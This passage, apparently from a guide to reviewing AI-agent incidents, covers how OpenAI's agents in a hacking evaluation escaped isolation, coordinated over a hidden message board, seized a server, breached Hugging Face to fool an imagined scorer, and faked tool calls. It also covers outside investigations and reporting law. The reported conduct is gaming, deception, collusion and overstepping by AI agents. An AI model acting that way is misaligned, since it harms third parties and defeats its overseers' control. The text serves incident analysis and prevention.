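It is easier to make deleted files recoverable than to prevent deletion entirely. Cowork offers a setting that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them. Overwriting a file can lose just as much, so a company also needs to keep old versions for longer than it usually takes to discover an error. A 48-hour recovery window would be little help if a faulty renewal price surfaced after three weeks. But keeping deleted data for months takes up storage, and the company may have promised customers to erase their data sooner.

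Permissions are also quick to test. An engineer can use the agent's new credentials to try to deploy through the deployment tool, directly on the server, and by editing the scripts that release code automatically. If every attempt fails, the company has learned more in ten minutes about whether the restriction works than it could from hundreds of sessions in which the agent chose not to deploy.

### Amazon's changes after its shopping-site outages

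Amazon reviewed a series of outages on its shopping site in March 2026. The company and the press disagree about AI's role in the outages and about the remedy.

| Claim | Source and response |
|---|---|
| One of the incidents involved AI tools | Amazon confirms this |
| AI-written code was involved | Amazon denies this for every incident |
| "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor in a trend of incidents | An internal document included this wording, which somebody deleted before the review meeting |
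| Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | The Financial Times reported this, and Amazon denies it |
| About 335 critical systems are under a 90-day "code safety reset" | Several outlets reported this from internal documents |

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) includes the deleted wording, and Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw both versions of the document. Somebody may have removed the phrase because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. The edit alone doesn't show which, so the confirmed part is still the one incident in which an engineer followed an agent's inaccurate advice.

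The Decoder describes the approval rule as covering all AI-assisted code changes, while Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement. The rule might not have caught the one confirmed case, because the engineer had acted on bad advice without using AI-written code and might not have labelled the change "AI-assisted". A senior engineer could perhaps have spotted the mistake, but the rule would add review work for people who already do a lot of it. Nolan cites a survey in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that correcting AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them.

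The reset seems better aimed because it depends on what a system does, not on who or what wrote the change. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the reset adds "controlled friction" to changes in systems that handle ordering and payments, while the company works on longer-term safeguards. This slows releases. The outage rate during those 90 days won't show whether the problem is solved, because engineers will also be making fewer changes. Outages per thousand changes, including the months after the extra checks end, would be a fairer measure.

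### OpenAI's pause and redeployment

OpenAI published an unusually full account of a corrective cycle in July 2026. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and gave some staff access to it under monitoring. Earlier models had generally stopped when they met a restriction. This one often kept looking for a way round, which the tests before release hadn't revealed. OpenAI then took these steps:

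1. It paused internal access to the model.
2. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, so that they resembled long sessions in real use.
3. It trained the model further. One problem was that the model became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and training on this kept its behaviour acceptable for longer.
4. It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. Users also got better tools for inspecting a session.
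5. It replayed past cases with the new safeguards in place.
6. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.

The order of these steps is a good model for other companies, especially keeping access closed until after the replays. OpenAI used both training, which should reduce the number of attempts, and a monitor to stop the rest. It also accepted more interruptions at first, then adjusted the monitor to reduce them.

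The evidence that it worked is weaker. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations were in its small set of replays or how much more misbehaviour the new safeguards caught, and it judged the severity of the missed cases itself. It also acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original action, because the model's choices vary and the rebuilt environment is imperfect. Several weeks without a serious circumvention is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions ran during that time.

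A commentary in the newsletter thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing but says OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the earlier monitoring caught the behaviour only afterwards. It also objects that the new system mostly catches attempts, when the real problem is that the model makes them. This second criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI did retrain the model, but the company should have published the number of attempts. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 100 of 1,000 sessions and a monitor stops 90% of the attempts, so ten get through. If a later model makes 300 attempts, 30 get through, even though the monitor is as good as before. A company testing a fix should therefore count attempts as well as how many get through.

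### How many clean replays are enough

Replays can explain why an agent acted, and they can also test whether a change prevents the action. The 95% limit for a run of clean results is the same as for ordinary reruns. It is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no recurrence in n independent replays, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

With 60 clean replays, p is about 4.9%. The company needs 300 clean replays to bring it down to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean replays gives nearly the same answers and is easy to do mentally.

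| Replays with no recurrence | Highest plausible rate | Recurrences in 1,000 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But if a company's agents run 1,000 sessions a month with production access, 60 clean replays are still consistent with up to 49 unapproved deployments a month. One recurrence in 60 replays would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

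The company should also replay the session without the fix. If the agent deploys in only 10% of those replays, there is a 12% chance that 20 replays with the fix would include no deployment even if the fix does nothing. This check is particularly important because replay is imperfect, as OpenAI warns, and an agent may behave well only because the copy lacks whatever provoked the original behavior.

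The formula is valid only if the replays are independent. Suppose a team replays six past incidents ten times each. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the situation, the 60 results give little more information than six would. With six results and no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 39%. Adding new situations would help, but running the same six incidents a hundred times each would make little difference.

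### Why replays may not represent new tasks

Replayed cases only include failures that somebody noticed. A company that detects outages well but quiet changes badly will have many outages to replay, and its fix may not address the quiet changes. Future tasks will also involve different code, instructions and tools, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

Test cases become less informative with repeated use. If engineers adjust a monitor until it catches every past incident, they have shown only that it can catch those incidents. Apollo Research avoided this problem when it tested auto mode for Anthropic. It shared one set of successful attacks, let Anthropic improve the classifier, and then tested it on another set that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the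 earlier version had caught. A company with 20 recorded near misses could design its fix around 12 and keep the other 8 for the final test.

Eventually the best evidence comes from real work. In the renewal-price case, the daily comparison of deployments with approvals will show whether unapproved releases continue. If there are none in 300 sessions, the limit is again about 1%, this time for the tasks that engineers actually set. That limit assumes the comparison catches every unapproved release. If it catches only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

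### Overdue actions and recurrences

The company can't test a change that nobody makes. For the renewal-price release, the list of corrective actions might look like this.

| Action | Owner | Due | Test before closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agents to stop before production | Engineer who ran the session | The same day | Replay the session with and without the instruction |
| Compare deployments with approvals every day | Release team | Two weeks | Add a fake unapproved release and see whether it appears |
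| Give agents their own credentials, without deployment rights | Head of platform | Six weeks | Try to deploy with them by every known route |

The third action is the most valuable and the most likely to be late. Until it passes its test, agents should work only in sessions that can't reach production. This restriction will annoy people, which gives the head of platform a good reason to finish. If theem deadline passes, the decision should go to a manager who can either add staff or accept the risk in writing until a stated date. A monthly list of overdue actions should rank them by worst credible harm, since one live credential may matter more than ten late documentation changes.

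Anthropic used similar conditions on a larger scale in 2026. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its previous work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic also froze changes to its model training environments, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and required each repaired one to pass a new check before use. Even so, reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Someone other than the owner should therefore run the closing test, and a second person should review a sample of dismissed warnings.

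A recurrence should reopen the review automatically. It need not look identical. If another agent uses a different engineer's credentials to change a production database, the contributing factor is the same even though nobody deployed anything. The new reviewer has to find out which of these happened:

- Nobody finished the corrective action, so the company needs to know why and who accepted the delay.
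- Somebody finished it, but an update or an exception later reversed it.
- The change is still in place, and the agent found another route.
- The change works as intended, but the original review chose the wrong cause.

A fix can be worth keeping even if the failure recurs once. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that 300 replays will all be clean, and the failure will then recur in about five of every 1,000 real sessions. That rate is a large improvement on the 30% before the change. The company should keep the instruction that achieved it and also remove the deployment rights.

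## Outside investigation and the Hugging Face breach

A company can usually review an event like the renewal-price deployment by itself, as long as somebody from outside the team takes part. It has all the records, and nobody outside the company suffered. It should bring in outsiders when:

- its own decisions may be among the causes, so the people who commission the review are also its subject
- customers or other organisations suffered harm, because they have little reason to take the company's word and may hold records it lacks
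- the conclusion will affect a release, because a finding of "low severity" is then worth money

All three were true of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, took part in related attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

The breach arose during a security evaluation. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software and had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards its customers get. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often a coding agent would do such a thing during ordinary engineering work at an ordinary company. It is useful here because several parties published reviews of it, so readers can compare what each was able to find out.

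### What independence requires

| Term | What the investigators need |
|---|---|
| Access | Complete records, selected by a rule they can check, and a working copy of the model |
| Time | Enough to come back with new questions after a first reading |
| Scope | A period that starts with the first warning, and freedom to ask what managers knew |
| Staff | Private interviews, with permission to discuss confidential matters |
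| Payment | No fee, or one that doesn't depend on the findings |
| Publication | The last word on the conclusions, and the right to say what the company removed |

An outside firm isn't necessarily independent in this sense. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other experts to help its lawyers. In such an arrangement, the client usually decides who sees the experts' work, however good it is.

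METR published a proposal for investigating AI agents a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the proposed investigations would cover what the agents did and why, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR said a full investigation might take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. On 29 July, the day after publishing the proposal, METR agreed with OpenAI on a narrower investigation.

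### How the breach came to light

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to similar activity in an evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
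| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
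| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside team publish their reports |

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. The alert came two days later and at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. While following it up, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

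Each company had half of the evidence, and the connection became clear only when they compared what they had. Companies that suffer or discover a breach should share such evidence early, even if they have no reason yet to suspect each other.

OpenAI also discovered its responsibility partly by luck. The alert of 19 July went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the Hugging Face breach. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have learned it was responsible only when Hugging Face traced the server address. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first intrusion on 11 July and 55 days after a team first saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

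### The warnings OpenAI didn't act on

The agents were supposed to use the internal server only to install software. In May, some of them began leaving messages there for one another, at first to ask for files they needed for their tasks but could not access.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Nobody discovered the administrator access until 5 July, after the agents had sent the server so much traffic that it stopped working.

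Another competent engineer might well have given the same advice on 27 June. Agents in a cyber evaluation are supposed to probe computers, so an alert about probing has an innocent explanation. But passing messages between supposedly isolated agents and reaching other systems were not part of the exercise.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers. It closed the routes it had found and removed a shared credential, but agents still had the same reasons to look for other routes. By the next day, agents in new evaluations had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

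OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board at that time, or understand its significance. Yet responders had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen something similar in May. If one person had read near-miss reports from both teams, they might have asked, before the evaluations resumed, why agents kept doing this.

Leaving the behaviour alone may also have made it worse. OpenAI notes that the earlier message board was available while it was training the agents that set up the July one. Those agents may have learned that looking for such a channel is useful, although nobody has shown this.

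OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

### Three reviews of one event

METR carried out the outside investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not yet seen.

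| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Traces of about 17,600 actions | Its own alerts, server records and trajectories, and details from Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces, and over 70,000 messages and files posted by agents |
| Period | The intrusion | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all records from 7 July onwards |
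| Question | What did the intruder do? | How did the agents get out, and what should change? | What did the agents do together, and why? |
| Main findings | An intruder had reached production systems | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | About 700 agents joined the attack, mostly in the hope of learning how to fool the test's scoring |
| Missing | The agents' instructions and reasoning, which OpenAI held | A full account of how staff handled the warnings, left to a separate review | The handling of the warnings, the effect of training, and the extent of the damage |

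Hugging Face used a language model to read the 17,600 actions. One person spending half a minute on each would have needed about 147 hours, which is too long to wait during a breach. Using the model was a reasonable way to find out quickly where the intruder had been. But somebody should check a sample by hand before relying on the model's reading for anything more exact, because a language model that METR used for the same kind of work made serious mistakes.

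No single review would have been enough. Hugging Face could best judge what had happened to its own systems, but it couldn't have explained the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had the widest range of records, but also the most to lose from what they showed. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the May and June warnings itself, but no outsider has published a check of that part of its account.

### What METR found about the agents' motives

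The evaluation, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software and told it to break in through one particular flaw. Its developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and many found the message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and some began organising the work of others.

The agents soon worked out the answers that the test expected. They didn't submit them, because they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't got the answers in the intended way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it and broke into Hugging Face partly to look for information about it.

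METR had a language model classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
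| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for around 60 of them and solutions for about 30. METR says the two motives are hard to separate, and it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

OpenAI describes the intrusion a little differently, saying the agents thought Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The best fix depends on which account is right. A company could hide solutions better if agents mainly wanted those, but if they mainly wanted to pass an impossible test, it would do more good to remove impossible tasks and give agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done. OpenAI's report also has a chapter on reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended work), so the two accounts may be closer than they look.

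Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. Another declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. None did, and some wrote that they had no way to. A company could give its agents a simple tool for reporting problems to a person, though these results suggest that few would use it unprompted.

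### How far to trust these findings

METR's team originally had two days at OpenAI but ended up with six, over three visits, and the extra time changed the results. By the second visit it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI's staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the team took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, it could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

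For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple rule that METR could check. The team already had some of them. This time the team traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the collection or to a script that such an agent had probably written. METR concludes that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. With one miss in 100, about 5% of the messages could still have come from elsewhere, but this collection is a much better basis for a report. Any reviewer with two kinds of record can check one against the other in the same way.

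The team didn't learn until its third visit that agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained a tool call that the agent had faked. All the fake calls METR found were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to prepare for deceiving the scorer, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report would have described a minority of the activity and treated all the transcripts as genuine.

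The team couldn't read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was awkward because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, it described a malicious code change at Hugging Face without making clear that the agent had disguised the change with a harmless description. When asked to check, a second instance suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

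The team also couldn't rerun the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible containment, but it ruled out the kind of resampling that led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation of its own models' break-ins. METR's account of motives therefore depends on what the agents wrote. OpenAI could have kept one working copy on an isolated machine for the investigators.

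### What the outside team wasn't asked

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives it as 7 to 13 July in a summary with the same title as the report, which matches the records the team saw, apart from one earlier transcript. METR says the switch to a new server on 6 July erased the earlier messages, while OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage. Both can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one, but in that case investigators should ask for the copy.

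OpenAI explained that the dates run from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator control of the server, to 13 July, when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. The dates make sense for a study of the attack itself, but they leave out the first warning in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

The agreed questions limited METR's investigation more than the dates did. The period included OpenAI's decision of 27 June to restart the evaluations, but METR could have answered all seven questions without learning why OpenAI made it. The questions were about the agents, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI had requested one of them, on whether the evaluation itself had contributed. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI's planned fixes.

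Later, in October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses.

### Payment and the right to publish

METR took no fee from OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations, although companies give it free access to their models. In this investigation the free access was worth about $400,000, all of it used for the analysis. The team couldn't have read the transcripts without it, so OpenAI could in effect decide how much the team analysed. OpenAI was generous in this case, and raised the usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

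The prospect of future work put greater pressure on METR. It admits knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. Given METR's admission, readers can trust the facts and still suspect that the tone is milder than it might have been.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but it had no control over opinions. It allowed 30 direct quotations from reasoning traces, compared with over 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased others. METR had secured the right to describe these terms, and states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. In the same week, one of the investigators called the breach "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

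### METR's agreement with Anthropic

In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four break-ins by Claude models. The terms are considerably broader.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days, which became six | Eight weeks, with an extension if both agree |
| Records | Almost entirely from the week of the incident | Transcripts from beyond the incidents as well |
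| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Result | Report published on 26 August | None listed by 23 November |

Access beyond the incidents is the most valuable of these because it lets METR look for earlier cases and find out whether the behaviour was part of a pattern. The OpenAI investigation excluded that question. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but an extension formally needs Anthropic's consent.

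As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates contained no report on the four incidents. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November, but eight weeks was the length of the initial agreement, not a publication deadline. The absence of a report does not by itself suggest a problem. The three visits to OpenAI were over by 16 August, and the resulting report still needed ten more days of writing, feedback and redaction.

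METR published other work on Anthropic that autumn, which is easy to mistake for the missing report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that a study of 5 November is separate from the investigation of the break-ins. METR's other projects show how much control over publication Anthropic has asked for in the past. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but made no redactions, and that they expect different terms in future. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR was free to say so.

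If Anthropic did the same to the report on the break-ins, the extra weeks and records would help METR reach better conclusions, but readers would have to take many of those conclusions on trust.

### Objections and replies

A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and argued that if companies won't offer this voluntarily, the law should require it after sufficiently severe incidents.

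METR is more favourable and calls the investigation an excellent precedent, because OpenAI brought outsiders in during its own inquiry, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited the team back when the data proved incomplete. The criticism of the terms is right, but stricter demands in July might have prevented any outside report. METR's team arrived nine days after OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, and its findings were public within four weeks of that.

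The companies say redaction protects their methods. OpenAI cited intellectual property. After the November study, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

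This argument is fair for how a company trains its models, but much weaker for alerts and decisions. Knowing who allowed an evaluation to continue on 27 June would not help a competitor build a better model. An agreement could let the company remove technical training details while protecting the investigators' right to publish what staff knew, when they knew it, and what they did next.

A much smaller company can use the same division. Suppose the renewal-price release had overcharged thousands of customers. The company could hire an experienced engineer from another firm to lead the review for a fixed fee. It could keep its pricing formula and its customers' names out of the published version. But the engineer should be free to look back as far as the day the agent first had production access, and to publish whether anyone had warned about it.

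## Reporting to authorities, customers and public databases

An outside investigation can take weeks, but the law sometimes requires an organisation to report an event within days. The deadline often runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the event, even if nobody knows the cause. The organisation therefore has to be able to send a short, accurate report when its own review has barely begun.

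### First notice, update and final report

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the EU AI Act's rule on serious incidents, requires a provider to report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident. In most cases the provider must also report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it is still looking for the cause. It can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and send the complete one later.

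European data protection regulators treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, which allows time for a quick check. With a coding agent, that will usually be when someone first understands what the agent did. The company should record who that was and when, because a regulator may ask why an earlier alert went unread.

Sidhu and colleagues propose an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, all linked by one reference number. They want reporters to mark important details as known, estimated or unknown. The table applies this to an invented case in which an agent deletes a travel company's bookings database.

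| | First notice | Update | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to send it | Before the deadline | When an important fact changes | When the review ends |
| Event | An agent deleted the database at 14:10 (known) | It also deleted that day's backup | Full timeline |
| Customers affected | 8,000 (estimated) | 6,200 (known) | 6,200, of whom 140 permanently lost a booking |
| Cause | Unknown | The agent's credential covered production | Contributing factors, with the evidence for each |
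| Response | Agents have no access to production | Staff have restored the previous night's backup | Corrective actions and test results |

The first notice should leave out the agent's motive, since an early explanation may turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic's did. The tool calls are enough at that stage.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's draft template asks for an incident's end date without defining what counts as the end. The travel company might restore its service within a day, but customers could still be arriving at hotels without a booking a month later, so the company should give both dates.

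Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason to save the records before repairing anything.

### Rules written for AI

Four sets of rules deal specifically with AI incidents. They apply to companies that develop or supply AI, so a company that only uses a coding agent will rarely have to report under them.

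| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | First report due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally applies, but probably covers no systems yet |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models, if they signed the code | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use |
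| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

**Article 73.** A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
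- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and the safety components of certain products. An ordinary coding agent doesn't fall into either group. The 2026 amending law, known as the Omnibus and published on EUR-Lex, clarifies that AI used only for tasks such as automation or quality control is a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety. But a coding agent could cause a serious incident in somebody else's high-risk system. If an agent released a faulty change to a hiring tool that made it reject applicants of one ethnic group, the tool's provider might have to report it.

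The Omnibus has made it unclear whether Article 73 has any practical effect yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that the Omnibus didn't postpone have applied since 2 August 2026. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones three sections of Chapter III, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it isn't among them. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

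However, the postponed sections include the rule that decides which systems are high-risk. Until that rule applies, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover. This is an inference from the wording, and the Commission could settle the question in its guidance on Article 73, which was due in August 2025. The Commission had published only a draft by the time of the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

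Even after these dates, a system already on the market will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly. Companies that let agents rewrite older high-risk systems should therefore track how much the agents have changed them.

A company that uses another company's high-risk AI system should know whom to contact at the provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the draft guidance transfers the provider's duties to the company using the system if that company can't reach the provider, for example because nobody answers within 24 hours.

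The European Commission (2025) left incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models out of its draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act. Developers of these models report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. The code of practice is voluntary, but the Act requires them to report serious incidents. The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus didn't delay these developers' duties.

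A developer that signed the code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by its model or the theft of the model's weights. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer should include data on near misses only if they seem connected to the serious incident. Ezell and colleagues criticised a late draft of the code because the EU asked for a root cause analysis without explaining how to do one or what evidence it needed.

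California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, and two others require death or bodily injury. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

This definition could cover some near misses. In the ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI's agents faked tool calls, apparently to prepare for deceiving a scorer. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for deception tests might not apply. But a scorer may not count as a control or a monitor, and the developer would make the initial judgement about catastrophic risk.

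New York adopted California's definition. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

### Duties more likely to apply to a coding agent

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes accidental loss or destruction as well as unauthorised access. A company must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

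The 72-hour limit applies to the company that decides how and why to use the data. A supplier that only stores or processes the data must tell that company without undue delay. PocketOS, for example, held the records of car-rental businesses. If such a company lost European customers' data, it would have to tell the rental businesses, and each would then have to decide whether to notify a regulator.

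The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's breach notification deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. White & Case wrote in August 2026 that the proposal was not yet law.

**Product security.** Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report severe security incidents affecting their products and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For incidents, a final report is due a month after the fuller notice. A purely web-based service usually falls outside the Act unless it supports a covered product.

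An incident can count as severe even if it has only the potential to harm the product's security. For instance, if an agent added a malicious package to a desktop program, the maker might have to report it before the code had run on any customer's machine. The Act is therefore one of the few laws that could require reporting something close to a near miss.

A customer contract may set a shorter deadline than any of these laws, or require notice of more kinds of incident. But it may not cover agent incidents. Many contracts require notice of "unauthorised access", and a supplier could argue that an agent using valid credentials had authorised access when it deleted the customer's data. A clearer clause might read: "The supplier will tell the customer within 48 hours of learning that an AI agent read, changed or deleted the customer's data without approval, whether or not the supplier knows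 why."

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts with model providers and testing vendors require notice of incidents that spread from the vendor's systems to their own. Such terms won't help organisations that have no contract with anyone involved. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, a security company's scanner automatically installed it to check for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into that company's systems.

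### Three events under these rules

| Event | AI-specific rules | Personal data law | Cyber Resilience Act | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless unapproved deployment | No report | No report, if no personal data was exposed | Probably no report | Notice only if the company promised, for example, that a person would review every change |
| Deleted customer database | Usually no report | Report within 72 hours if people are at risk | Report only if the loss affects a covered product's security | Notice usually required |
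| Access to another organisation's system | The model's developer may have to report it within five days | The other organisation may have to report it, once it knows | The maker of the software the agent broke into may have to report the flaw | Often no contract between the two |

The table assumes that the company operates in the EU and that the deleted database contained personal data. If staff restored everything within minutes from a current backup, the answer in the second row could change, because the risk to customers might be too small to require a report. The company would still have to record the breach.

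The third row shows the largest gap. The organisation that has to report a breach may not know about it, and the company that knows may have no clear duty to tell it. The agent's operator should tell the affected organisation at once, even if no law requires it.

### The delay in the Medicare case

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. It told the Australian government on 10 September and later called its own response inadequate.

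The notice came 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it, depending on when in August that was. OpenAI would have missed the GDPR's 72-hour limit in any case, although the GDPR didn't govern this notice. Companies can give notice much faster. For example, OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' probable role on the day it reached that conclusion. Anthropic took three days after staff identified the incidents to begin contacting the organisations its models had broken into.

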